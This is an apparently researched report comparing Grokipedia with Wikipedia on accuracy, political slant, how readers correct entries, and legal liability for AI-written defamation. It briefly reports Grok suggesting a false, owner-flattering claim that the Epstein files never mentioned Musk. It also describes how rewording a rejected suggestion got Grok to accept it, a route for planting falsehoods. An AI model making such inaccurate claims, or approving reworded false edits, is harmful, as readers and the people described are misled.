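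Other AI search tools have done far worse on the narrower task of citing news articles. In a March 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, eight of them gave wrong answers more than 60 percent of the time (Fortune, 2025). The models have changed a great deal since then.

### The missing test

The October 2026 review of research on Grokipedia by Mehdizadeh and colleagues mentions no blind error count by experts like the one Nature ran. FutureHouse ran a similar test, but it was of a different system, WikiCrow, and covered only genes.

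A good test would draw random articles from the current Grokipedia, pair them with the matching Wikipedia articles, and put both into the same format. Experts would mark false statements and serious omissions, then check the cited sources. The test would also need a separate group of widely read articles, because a purely random sample would consist mostly of pages that hardly anyone visits.

The organizers would have to count errors both per article and per 1,000 words. Counting per article penalizes Grokipedia for its much longer articles, while counting per word rewards padding, since explaining a rating scale eight times adds hundreds of correct words. It would also be difficult to hide an article's origin from the experts, because anyone who has read a few Grokipedia entries would recognize the repetition. The organizers might have to give the experts single sections of similar length,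 but that would hide some of the repetition readers complain about.

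## Do machine-written articles remove political slant or move it?

Even an encyclopedia without false sentences could be politically slanted, because its writers choose which facts to include, which to put first and what words to use. Grokipedia's main selling point was that a model would make these choices more fairly than Wikipedia's volunteers. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, connect that pitch to Musk's attacks on what he calls "Wokepedia". In December 2024 he told people to stop donating to Wikipedia until it restored balance to its editing.

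Slant is hard to measure directly, so researchers measure things that tend to go with it. They have counted loaded phrases, scored the tone of articles, rated the newspapers that articles cite, and asked language models to judge the slant.

### Does Wikipedia lean left?

The most careful test of the charge that Wikipedia is politically slanted is *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018), which matched 3,918 articles on American politics in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica as they stood on 8 June 2012. The study scored each article's vocabulary with a method first developed for newspapers, based on phrases that one party favors. An article that says "death tax" instead of "estate tax", for example, scores as more Republican.

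Comparing two articles on the same subject shows which leans further without requiring a definition of neutrality. Slant would otherwise be almost impossible to measure, because nobody can say exactly what a perfectly neutral article on abortion would look like. Pairing also controls for the fact that some subjects attract loaded language whoever writes about them.

Wikipedia's articles leaned more Democratic than Britannica's and were further from the center overall, but the gap shrank with revision and was negligible for heavily revised articles. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, so they contained more partisan phrases in total, but the difference per word was barely meaningful.

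The link with revisions fits Shi and colleagues' finding that opponents who edit together write better articles. It doesn't prove that revising an article removes its slant, since the study compared different articles at one moment. In 2012, the same two researchers suggested a different explanation. According to Wikipedia's article on its own ideological bias, they found that early articles leaned Democratic and mostly kept their slant, and that the average became more balanced because newer articles leaned the other way. The Wikipedia article also describes a 2023 comparison on controversial topics, in which Wikipedia's slant was not significantly bigger than Britannica's, while Conservapedia and the left-leaning RationalWiki were more one-sided.

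Newer evidence on tone is less favorable to Wikipedia. David Rozado of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, concluded in 2024 that Wikipedia was "more likely to attach negative sentiment" to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones, according to the German broadcaster DW. Vlahos and colleagues describe this tendency, which includes the treatment of public figures, as mild to moderate. But tone is a limited measure of slant, because even a fair biography of a politician who went to prison will contain many negative words. A difference in tone could therefore come from the editors or from the politicians' careers.

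Musk and Sacks are probably right that Wikipedia's political articles have leaned left, but "hopelessly biased" greatly exaggerates what these studies found.

### Where the news sources moved

Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, took the 20,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors had changed most often and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia in November 2025. They first measured how much of each article Grok had rewritten, using eight scores that compared the two versions' words, short phrases, meaning and style. The scores mostly rose and fell together, so Mohammadi and Yasseri used principal components analysis to combine them into the single scale that best summarized them, which captured 94 percent of their variation.

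About 34 percent of the articles were close copies of Wikipedia and the other 66 percent differed a lot, with few in between. The researchers then gave each article a political score by averaging published ratings of the news outlets it cited, and subtracted Wikipedia's score from Grokipedia's.

The sources hardly changed in the articles that Grokipedia copied closely from Wikipedia. In the rewritten articles they moved to the right on average, although many individual articles moved left. An earlier version of the study, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), measured the shift on a scale from 100 percent left-leaning to 100 percent right-leaning. News sources in the rewritten articles averaged about 31 percent left-leaning on Wikipedia and 25 percent on Grokipedia, so they moved 6 points on a 200-point scale and still leaned left on average.

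That is a modest change for a project that promised to purge propaganda, but an average can hide larger changes on particular subjects. The final paper sorted the articles into 14 topics and found the strongest rightward shifts in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was among the most heavily rewritten topics but not among the top three for shifts in sources. The earlier version listed languages and business after religion and history, so only the first two rankings seem secure.

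Cited outlets are a rough guide to an article's politics, because an article can cite a newspaper in order to dispute it. The political ratings of outlets also cover mainly news sites that people share widely on social media, which leaves out much of what Grokipedia cites, such as think tanks and NGOs. Grokipedia cites these much more than Wikipedia does, and many think tanks have strong political views.

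The ratings also place outlets on an American scale, from Democratic to Republican. This scale works reasonably well for an article on the Reagan administration, but it's less clear what a "rightward shift" means in an article on the partition of India or the Protestant Reformation. This is a serious limitation because religion and history had the largest shifts.

### Which pages Grok rewrote

If slant enters mostly through rewriting, it matters which pages Grok rewrites. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) studied this using nearly the whole launch edition, which had entries for only a fraction of Wikipedia's articles. Popularity was the best predictor of whether a page got an entry. With other features held constant, a page in the lowest of four readership groups had a 0.5 percent chance of appearing, compared with 83 percent for one in the highest group.

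Among the pages that did appear, rewriting followed a different pattern. Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references (the strongest predictor) and pages that editors had recently changed or fought over, and more likely to copy the most widely read pages. Bayer and Mitchsavl point out that Hadad and colleagues counted any entry with the Wikipedia footer as a copy, though Triedman and Mantzarlis had found that such entries often differ slightly from the original.

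Grok therefore did the most rewriting where Wikipedia's editors disagreed most. This could be because xAI wanted to correct Wikipedia's politics, or because the pipeline worked better on subjects with many sources. Only xAI's unpublished instructions would settle the question.

Hadad and colleagues also looked at how articles open, since many readers read only the introduction. They had a language model mark each sentence that praised the subject or dwelt on controversy in the introductions of 374 widely read pages on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The two encyclopedias tended to praise the same subjects, with correlations from 0.47 for American politics to 0.65 for geopolitics.

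The exceptions were mainly in American politics. Grokipedia's introductions had more praise and less controversy for Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, the conservative plan for a second Trump administration. The conspiracy group had similar exceptions, including Rudy Giuliani and Alex Jones. These are the named outliers in a small sample, but nearly all are on the same side. Shu, Karell and colleagues found in an experiment that slanted summaries can change readers' opinions, so this kind of framing can matter even when the facts are right.

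Beyond the introductions, the two encyclopedias were more alike. When Hadad and colleagues mapped who supports or opposes whom in the articles, more than three quarters of the people and organizations came out almost the same in both. In most of its rewriting, Grok evidently kept the story that Wikipedia's editors had put together.

### Six divisive subjects

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on six of the subjects that divide Americans most: abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, was trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles and scored every sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

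Most articles in both encyclopedias leaned left on average. Grokipedia's articles were further right on all six subjects, and those on cannabis and gun control crossed to the right of center, at about 0.6. On four subjects, Grokipedia's sentences tended to cluster at both ends of the scale, so an article could contain a lot of material from both sides.

The encyclopedias also ordered their material differently. People read only about 18 percent of the words on a typical web page, so Eibl and colleagues checked what came in the first 18 percent of each article. They scored, from 0 to 1, how early each article put left-leaning and right-leaning sentences. The encyclopedias' scores differed by an average of 0.07 for left-leaning sentences and 0.28 for right-leaning ones, which Grokipedia tended to put earlier.

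On gun control, the classifier labeled as left-leaning a Wikipedia sentence reporting a study in which waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 percent, and a Grokipedia sentence giving the number of children and adults killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School. It labeled as right-leaning a Grokipedia sentence about a Czech constitutional amendment on armed self-defense. All three could appear in a fair article. The classifier seems to respond to which side would want to mention a fact, so its scores describe the mix of material and are weak evidence of whether the mix is fair. With only six articles from each encyclopedia, a few such sentences could also move the averages noticeably.

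### Politicians' biographies

Biographies give researchers many more articles to compare, and researchers can also check the results against politicians' known positions. Vlahos and colleagues collected 1,394 pairs of articles on people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They had four language models rate each article on a scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in the subject's favor. Grokipedia doesn't define neutrality, so the models' instructions used a definition based on Wikipedia's policy.

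The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. Most of the bias in both encyclopedias favored the politician.

| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% |

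Every model used as a judge, including Grok, rated Wikipedia articles neutral more often than Grokipedia articles. But the judges differed far more than the encyclopedias did. Claude and DeepSeek were 69 points apart on the same Grokipedia articles, while the average gap between the two encyclopedias was 9 points. Any figure for the share of biased articles therefore depends mostly on which model judges them.

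A panel of AI judges helps only if their slants differ. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that finds most leading models left of center, with Claude a typical case and mixed results for Grok. If all four judges leaned left, they might all rate a left-leaning article as neutral. Grok's verdict against its own encyclopedia is the best counterevidence, but Grok's gap was only 4.4 points, and some tests place Grok on the left as well. Nobody compared the ratings with those of human readers.

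Vlahos and colleagues tested which of experts' ratings of a politician's party on nine issues predicted a favorable article. On Grokipedia, the strongest predictor was a right-wing position on the economy. Politicians from parties that supported equality for LGBT people had slightly less favorable articles than others on Grokipedia and slightly more favorable ones on Wikipedia. The nine issues together explained 22 percent of the variation in how favorable articles were on Grokipedia but only 6 percent on Wikipedia, so a politician's ideology made more difference to the tone of the Grokipedia article.

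*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found something similar with a different method. It compared biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to the present Congress. For each sentence, a classifier estimated how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's lean was the average difference between these two estimates.

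One example is a sentence about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law in April 2019 banning abortion once a doctor can detect a fetal heartbeat. Wikipedia's sentence says roughly that. Grokipedia's begins by describing DeWine as a longtime pro-life advocate and adds that a heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks. Both sentences report the same event, but Grokipedia's makes the signing look like an act of principle and uses "pro-life", his own side's name for its position. The classifier put the chance that the author supported conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 100 percent for Grokipedia's.

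That is a large jump for one added phrase. It's also debatable whether the phrase is slanted. A reader might reasonably want to know that DeWine had long opposed abortion, and opponents of such laws often stress the six-week detail. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot separate taking a politician's side from describing his views.

In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53 percent of Democrats'. The average slant of Democrats' biographies was nearly the same on both sites. Grokipedia's partial rewrite in March made no real difference, as the averages in November were almost the same. A separate count found that phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's Republican biographies but not in its Democratic ones. That count did not use a language model, so slant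 in a model's ratings can't explain the result.

Koch and Posztos argue that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' positions instead of favoring a party. They used a standard score, from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative, for the 1,022 politicians with a voting record in Congress. As a politician's score rose, their article's lean rose about twice as fast on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Perhaps the model writes about each politician as their supporters would.

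Their own equation suggests both exaggeration and a general move to the right. The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was about 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's score, so a politician exactly in the center would move right, and only those who scored below about −0.3 would move left.

There was no sign that Grokipedia treated Musk's allies more favorably than other Republicans. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, the test could not have detected a small difference.

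The two studies of biographies reached different results for liberals. Koch and Posztos found that articles about the most liberal Americans moved left, which would fit sympathetic coverage, while Vlahos and colleagues found less favorable articles about politicians from socially liberal parties. The difference may come from the samples, since one is American and the other worldwide. A classifier might also rate a hostile article as left-leaning if it dwells on a politician's liberal positions.

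### Slanted compared with what?

Nearly all of these studies measure how much Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, not how far it is from the truth. If Wikipedia leans left, an encyclopedia that corrected that lean would also show a rightward shift. Musk's supporters could therefore accept all of the studies' measurements and still say that Grokipedia was working as intended.

The biographies partly answer this question. Conservative politicians moved much further right than moderates, and the most liberal politicians moved left. Correcting a uniform left lean in Wikipedia would have moved every politician right by about the same amount. Someone could still argue that Wikipedia makes all politicians sound too alike, but Musk and Sacks made a different complaint.

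Comparing sources raises a similar problem. Triedman and Mantzarlis report in *What did Elon change?* that Grokipedia's sourcing is looser than Wikipedia's, especially in articles on elected officials and controversial topics. Anyone who thinks Wikipedia's judgments of reliability lean left will discount that finding. Comparing both with a third encyclopedia would help, and Greenstein and Zhu's method would work for this. If Grokipedia's political articles were closer to Britannica's than Wikipedia's are, that would give some support to the claim that Grokipedia corrects Wikipedia's slant, though Britannica has its own point of view.

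People also disagree about what neutral means. Sanger's test with ChatGPT favored Grokipedia, while Vlahos and colleagues found the opposite. Part of the reason may be that Sanger told ChatGPT to penalize articles for taking a side, while Vlahos and colleagues asked for views in proportion to their significance. An article on climate change that gave skeptics equal space could do well under Sanger's rule and badly under the other.

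Vlahos and colleagues checked whether their definition of neutrality favored Wikipedia by removing it from the instructions and rerunning 100 pairs. About 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same, which shows that the models already had a similar idea of neutrality. The models probably learned a good deal of it from Wikipedia.

Mohammadi thinks the larger change is in how slant gets into an article. She says in Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) that machine writing "does not remove bias" but changes where it enters, often making it less visible. If a Wikipedia editor called DeWine a longtime pro-life advocate, the edit would appear in the article's public revision history, and another editor could object on the talk page. In Grokipedia, the phrase could have come from the prompt, the retrieved pages or the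 model's training, and nobody outside xAI can tell which.

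## Can readers see and correct what a model wrote?

A reader who thinks "longtime pro-life advocate" is slanted can highlight the phrase on Grokipedia and ask Grok to remove it. How contestable the encyclopedia is depends on what she can do before and after that request:

1. See how the text has changed over time.
2. Submit an objection.
3. Get a decision with reasons.
4. Appeal the decision to someone who did not make it.

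None of these guarantees that she wins, since an encyclopedia has to turn down bad corrections too.

DiResta described Grokipedia at launch as having no talk pages and "just a suggestion box" for sending notes to the chatbot. In November 2025, PolitiFact could not tell whether a person or Grok corrected errors. The site later added a public log of suggestions to each article.

### One suggested edit

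In January 2026 Charlie Savage, who covers national security for the New York Times, wrote on his blog that the Grokipedia entry about him described controversies that never happened. In one, a National Review writer accused him on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in a Times article of 30 July. Neither article existed, and the plea agreement, by the former FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith, did not exist until 19 August.

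*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes what followed. An experienced Wikipedia editor who uses the pseudonym Virginia Belmont had already sent Grokipedia more than 100 suggestions, and she offered to request a correction. She highlighted the heading of the controversies section, asked Grok to review Savage's blog post and make any necessary corrections, and cited the post as evidence.

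Grok rejected the request as "too vague and broad" because it proposed no specific changes and went beyond the highlighted heading. Grok also objected that the only evidence was a self-published post by the article's subject, who might want to counter criticism, and that no authoritative source confirmed the errors.

Savage thought the policy was reasonable in general but unworkable for hallucinations, because nobody publishes an article to report that an imaginary event did not happen. He suggested that Belmont try again with only the accusation about the plea agreement, and add a Justice Department press release showing when Clinesmith pleaded guilty. This time Grok deleted the passage, on the grounds that the date made a detailed article in July unlikely.

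In the first verdict, the blog post's origin with Savage counted against it, but in the second Grok called the same post "reliable as it originates from the subject of the article". The press release was a good reason to change the decision on the passage, but it had no bearing on whether people are reliable sources about themselves.

Grok also put the burden of proof on the wrong side. It looked for proof that the accusation was false, while Wikipedia's rules on living people would have let any editor remove the accusation at once. xAI could probably fix this by changing Grok's instructions.

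Savage himself then persuaded Grok to correct or delete most of the other false claims, after hesitating because Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves. But he had help from an experienced editor and an official document whose date supported his case, and many people would have given up after the first refusal.

### Grok as editor and judge

The log marks a suggestion as "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and then "implemented" if Grok has put the change into the article. For some months Grokipedia also had a live feed of edits across the whole site, which the Tow Center used to build a dataset covering October 2025 to January 2026. The median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson.

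CJR reported in February 2026 that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. In one case, it suggested adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters. It then rejected the idea because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement", a decision many Wikipedia editors would also have made.

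A model that reviews its own work is still a weak check, since it will probably miss the same errors it missed while writing. Grok's suggestions also seemed to come from the day's news and trending topics on X, which are unreliable sources. On 31 January, a day after the American government released a batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times.

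People mostly used the form to argue about famous subjects. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that received at least two edits on both sites in the first weeks after the launch. On Wikipedia, the pages with the largest share of contributors were about subjects in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died, and Zohran Mamdani, who had just won an election. On Grokipedia, they were about Musk and his companies, Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. This pattern may have changed as the site grew, but it suggests an error about a little-known person will usually last until that person notices it.

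The wording of a request also matters. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* (Hart, 2025) describes Grok rejecting a suggestion as unnecessary and then accepting a similar one with different phrasing. Anyone who wants to plant a false claim can likewise reword it until Grok accepts it. Wikipedia's administrators can block such people or lock the page, but Hart could not tell whether Grokipedia had any equivalent. The Tow Center's data contained spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically, along with real corrections.

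### The queue that stopped

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested an easy change. SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June, and its entry didn't mention this. Their suggestion got no decision, and neither did the same suggestion from other users, some of whom had made it as early as the day after the sale.

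DiResta and Robertson then looked for the site's most popular pages, where activity was most likely. Grokipedia has no public ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles containing whatever word a reader types. They entered the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's titles, which gave them more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits.

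No suggestion had a decision dated within the previous three months. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, and all later suggestions were still waiting. Suggestions had stalled in the same way on the largest political entries and on the page of a second-division football club. To check whether Grok was still changing articles outside the suggestion queue, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

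Before the halt, Grok had approved 76.5 percent of factual edits. Nobody has checked a large sample of these approvals against the facts, and some may have been mistakes. The approval rate comes from a sample that favors popular pages, so it could be different for obscure ones.

DiResta and Robertson doubt that junk overwhelmed the system, because 97 percent of suggestions were tagged as updates to information. The tag is weak evidence, since people can also submit false claims as updates. The timing is more convincing. Grok's own suggestions, 57.8 percent of the total, stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before Grok stopped reviewing everyone else's. This looks more like a company shutting down a system than a system breaking under the load.

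By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were still sending in about 216 a week. At that rate, only about 3,200 would have arrived in the fifteen weeks since the halt, so most of the rest were probably already waiting when it began.

The halt was hardest on a few very committed volunteers. Thirteen people had made 42.6 percent of all human suggestions, and the most active had sent more than 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. One frequent contributor wrote on X that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but had no news. If Savage had found the false claims three months later, he would have had no way to get them removed.

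### A log that changed afterwards

The log was also an unreliable record of past decisions. When DiResta and Robertson compared the Tow Center's records with the live site, they found many suggestions once marked "accepted" that were now marked "rejected".

The mass rewrite of 14 March seems to have caused Grokipedia to relabel approved suggestions as rejected. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. Where the rewrite had changed that passage, the software could no longer find it, so it marked the suggestion as rejected and added the message "Highlighted section not found." The Tow Center's copy has ten approved suggestions from launch week on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes they asked for.

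This was probably a bug, and it did little harm to the articles. But a contributor looking at the log would conclude that Grok had rejected her work, and a researcher would undercount approvals. DiResta and Robertson could see the problem only because the Tow Center had saved its own copy of the live feed, which stopped working sometime between mid-January and early March.

The log also doesn't keep earlier versions of articles. Savage had to link to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to show readers what his entry used to say, and DiResta and Robertson used the same archive to check whether articles had changed.

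### What came back in September

The feed of edits came back in late September 2026, when Grok began reviewing suggestions again. According to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese report on the redesign, the home page now lists the latest edits, and a new live page shows more of the recent changes at once than the old one did. The report describes only small changes to the article pages, such as a neater box of key facts and tighter line spacing.

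Readers can again send in objections and expect an answer. It is unclear whether Grok has worked through the 13,002 waiting suggestions, or whether the company, now called SpaceXAI, has corrected the mislabelled ones. There is still no sign of an appeal process, but a reader who disagrees with Grok's decision can reword the request and send it again.

### Wikipedia under the same tests

Wikipedia does best on edit history, though its public record has a few gaps. Administrators can hide old versions that contain, for example, serious defamation, and when they delete an article, its history also disappears from public view.

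Readers can edit most Wikipedia pages themselves, but administrators often lock disputed pages to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. They lock some of the most bitterly disputed subjects, such as the Arab-Israeli conflict, to accounts with 30 days and 500 edits. Anyone else has to post a request on the talk page and wait for an editor who can make the change. A newcomer with a good correction to a famous article may therefore have an easier time on Grokipedia.

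Wikipedia is weakest at giving reasons. Editors are supposed to explain a revert, but a newcomer may get only two words or a link to a policy she has never read. Nobody has to reply when she asks what it means, and in 2010 editors using the fast anti-vandalism program Huggle rarely replied. Grok writes a paragraph about each decision, though its reasons can be inconsistent.

Wikipedia is much stronger on appeals. A reader who loses an argument on a talk page can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, take the question to a noticeboard, or open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to weigh in and normally runs for 30 days. An elected Arbitration Committee handles the most serious cases about editors' behavior. Someone with a complaint about their own biography can also email a team of volunteers.

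This process takes time and stamina. A dispute over one sentence can last a month, and people who know the procedures have an advantage. Appeals also fail when the same group controls every stage, as happened for years on Croatian Wikipedia. Critics there eventually needed help from outside their own edition, but they could get it, and the public history gave them evidence to show to outsiders.

### Is a fast answer better?

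Most readers who spot an error want it fixed and have no interest in encyclopedia politics. A model that answers in three minutes may well suit them better than a talk page. They can use it at any hour without knowing any jargon, and it has no personal ties to other editors, which matters to people who distrust Wikipedia's volunteers. *The World According to Grok*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, argues that Grokipedia has a real constituency for political reasons. These people are unlikely to be reassured by the chance to appeal to more Wikipedia editors.

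This is a good argument for simple corrections, such as a wrong date or a missing share sale, where a source settles the matter. It is weaker for disputes about emphasis or whom to believe, because the answer depends on who decides. Speed also helps people who want to add falsehoods. On Wikipedia another reader can undo their work in seconds, but on Grokipedia that reader has to get Grok to reverse its earlier decision.

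Researchers could test how well each system serves ordinary readers by collecting known errors from both encyclopedias, having people with new accounts try to correct them, and recording how many corrections went through and how long they took. They would also need to test how easily false corrections get in, since a high approval rate could mean that Grok is good at recognizing valid corrections or that it approves most of what people send it. This second test would be harder to run ethically on a live site.

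Even a fast and accurate reviewer would need to keep a better record than Grokipedia has kept so far:

- Every published version of each article, including those that a mass rewrite replaces.
- Each suggestion, attached to the version its author was reading, so that later changes to the article cannot orphan it.
- Each decision and its reasons, along with the version of the model and the instructions it was following.
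- Later changes to a decision as new entries, with the old ones left in place.
- A public notice whenever reviewing stops.

Most of this is ordinary software, and Wikipedia has kept the first of these records for more than two decades. xAI would find it most awkward to release the instructions, which it has not published. Without them, an outsider who sees Grok make opposite decisions on similar requests can't tell whether the rules changed or the model was inconsistent. The written reasons don't settle this, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

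The record should also be easy to download, so that others can keep copies, as the Tow Center did. If a company holds the only copy, it can change the record without anyone being able to prove that it did.

Appeals would cost more, because they need a reviewer who doesn't make the same mistakes as Grok. A model from another company could take the routine cases, and people could decide the rest. They would see only the requests that Grok had rejected and readers had appealed, probably a small fraction of the total.

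AI Overviews are further from passing these tests. Google lets people send feedback on an overview but publishes no log of complaints or decisions.

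## Who is legally responsible for a false entry?

James Keene once worked as an FBI informant inside a prison to gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. According to his lawsuit, people who searched Google for "Jimmy Keene net worth" in May 2025 got an AI Overview saying that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that each overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of these claims.

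Who Keene could sue depends on where the sentence appeared. It appeared in Google's overview, so he sued Google. If a volunteer had put it in his Wikipedia biography, American law would let him sue the volunteer but almost certainly not the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. If it had appeared on Grokipedia, he could have used the correction form. If that failed, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) would be the obvious defendant, since no volunteer would have written the entry.

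### Hosts and authors

The difference comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Normally, whoever repeats a false accusation is as responsible as the person who first made it, so a newspaper can't excuse a libel by showing that it came from a reader's letter. But online, Section 230 bars courts from treating a website, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This lets the Wikimedia Foundation host millions of articles without having lawyers review them.

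Volunteers have no such protection for sentences they write themselves. Many are anonymous, though, and a plaintiff may need a court order to get the Foundation's records on them, which often contain little more than an IP address.

A website loses the protection of Section 230 when it helps write the text. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and Google seems to meet that definition when its own model writes a sentence. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have both said it doesn't cover generative AI.

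AI companies could reply that search engines have long shown extracts from other people's pages, and that a summary is just an extract in different words. This is a decent argument when the summary is faithful, but it doesn't help with Keene's life sentence, if his account is right, because nobody else had provided that information. The sentence about DiResta and the 22 million tweets is a closer case, since Mike Benz had spread the claim before Grok repeated it. A company might therefore be legally safer when its model copies a falsehood than when it invents one, although the harm to the person is the same.

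Grokipedia contains both copied text and text written by Grok. Many of its entries are close copies of Wikipedia's, and if one carried over a libel unchanged, the company could argue that a volunteer had provided it. That argument is much weaker for text Grok has rewritten. Suggested edits fall in between, because a reader supplies the claim but Grok approves it and writes the sentence.

Section 230 has played little part in the lawsuits so far. When Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, none of its three arguments was based on Section 230.

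### Proving fault when nobody wrote the sentence

In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the judge listed five things that a plaintiff must show under Delaware law:

1. The statement was defamatory.
2. It reached a third party.
3. It referred to the plaintiff.
4. The third party understood its defamatory meaning.
5. It caused injury.

A plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person must usually prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

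AI text complicates several of these requirements. An overview may appear only once, on one stranger's screen, so the plaintiff may never learn who read it. It can also be unclear whether the text refers to the plaintiff when a model merges two people, as Grokipedia did with Bill Adair and a baseball player of the same name.

Fault is the hardest element to prove. When a newspaper prints a false story, lawyers can question the reporter and read her notes. When a model writes a false sentence, quite possibly nobody at the company saw it before the public did. The Delaware judge said that when the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff must show that the people in it who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Plaintiffs have tried to show this by arguing that the company knew its model made things up, ignored specific complaints, or designed the model to do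 harm.

| Case | Claim about the plaintiff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Embezzled money from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Took part in the January 6 Capitol riot | Settled in 2025 after about four months |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Faced a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
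| Keene v. Google | Was serving life for murder | Judge let most of it proceed in September 2026 |

### A reader who did not believe it

Only one of these cases has reached a judgment, and OpenAI won it. The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts radio programs about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and it falsely answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's funds.

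Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains the judge's three reasons for ruling against Walters. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read its disclaimers, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. Third, he admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

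Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a model known to hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which Walters called the company "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who repeats a rumor after saying it might not be true. This is a fair point about disclaimers, but his case was a poor one for making it, because the only person known to have read the false output hadn't believed it.

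Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit was terrible, warns against reading much into its outcome. He notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, no suit of this kind can succeed. He also points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice favors the company, because it largely sets that practice.

The judge in Keene's case, Thomas Durkin, refused to follow the Walters ruling. Google argued that its overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes", and that readers could easily check the linked page. Durkin said he couldn't settle at that stage whether the warning had appeared at all, because the parties disputed it. He also thought that someone who types a question into Google wants facts, and that a link to a source makes further checking seem unnecessary.

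Grokipedia would probably resemble Google more than ChatGPT under this reasoning. It is presented as an encyclopedia, and its entries carry the caption "fact-checked by Grok", so its owner would struggle to argue that readers shouldn't have taken an entry as fact.

### Complaints that went unheeded

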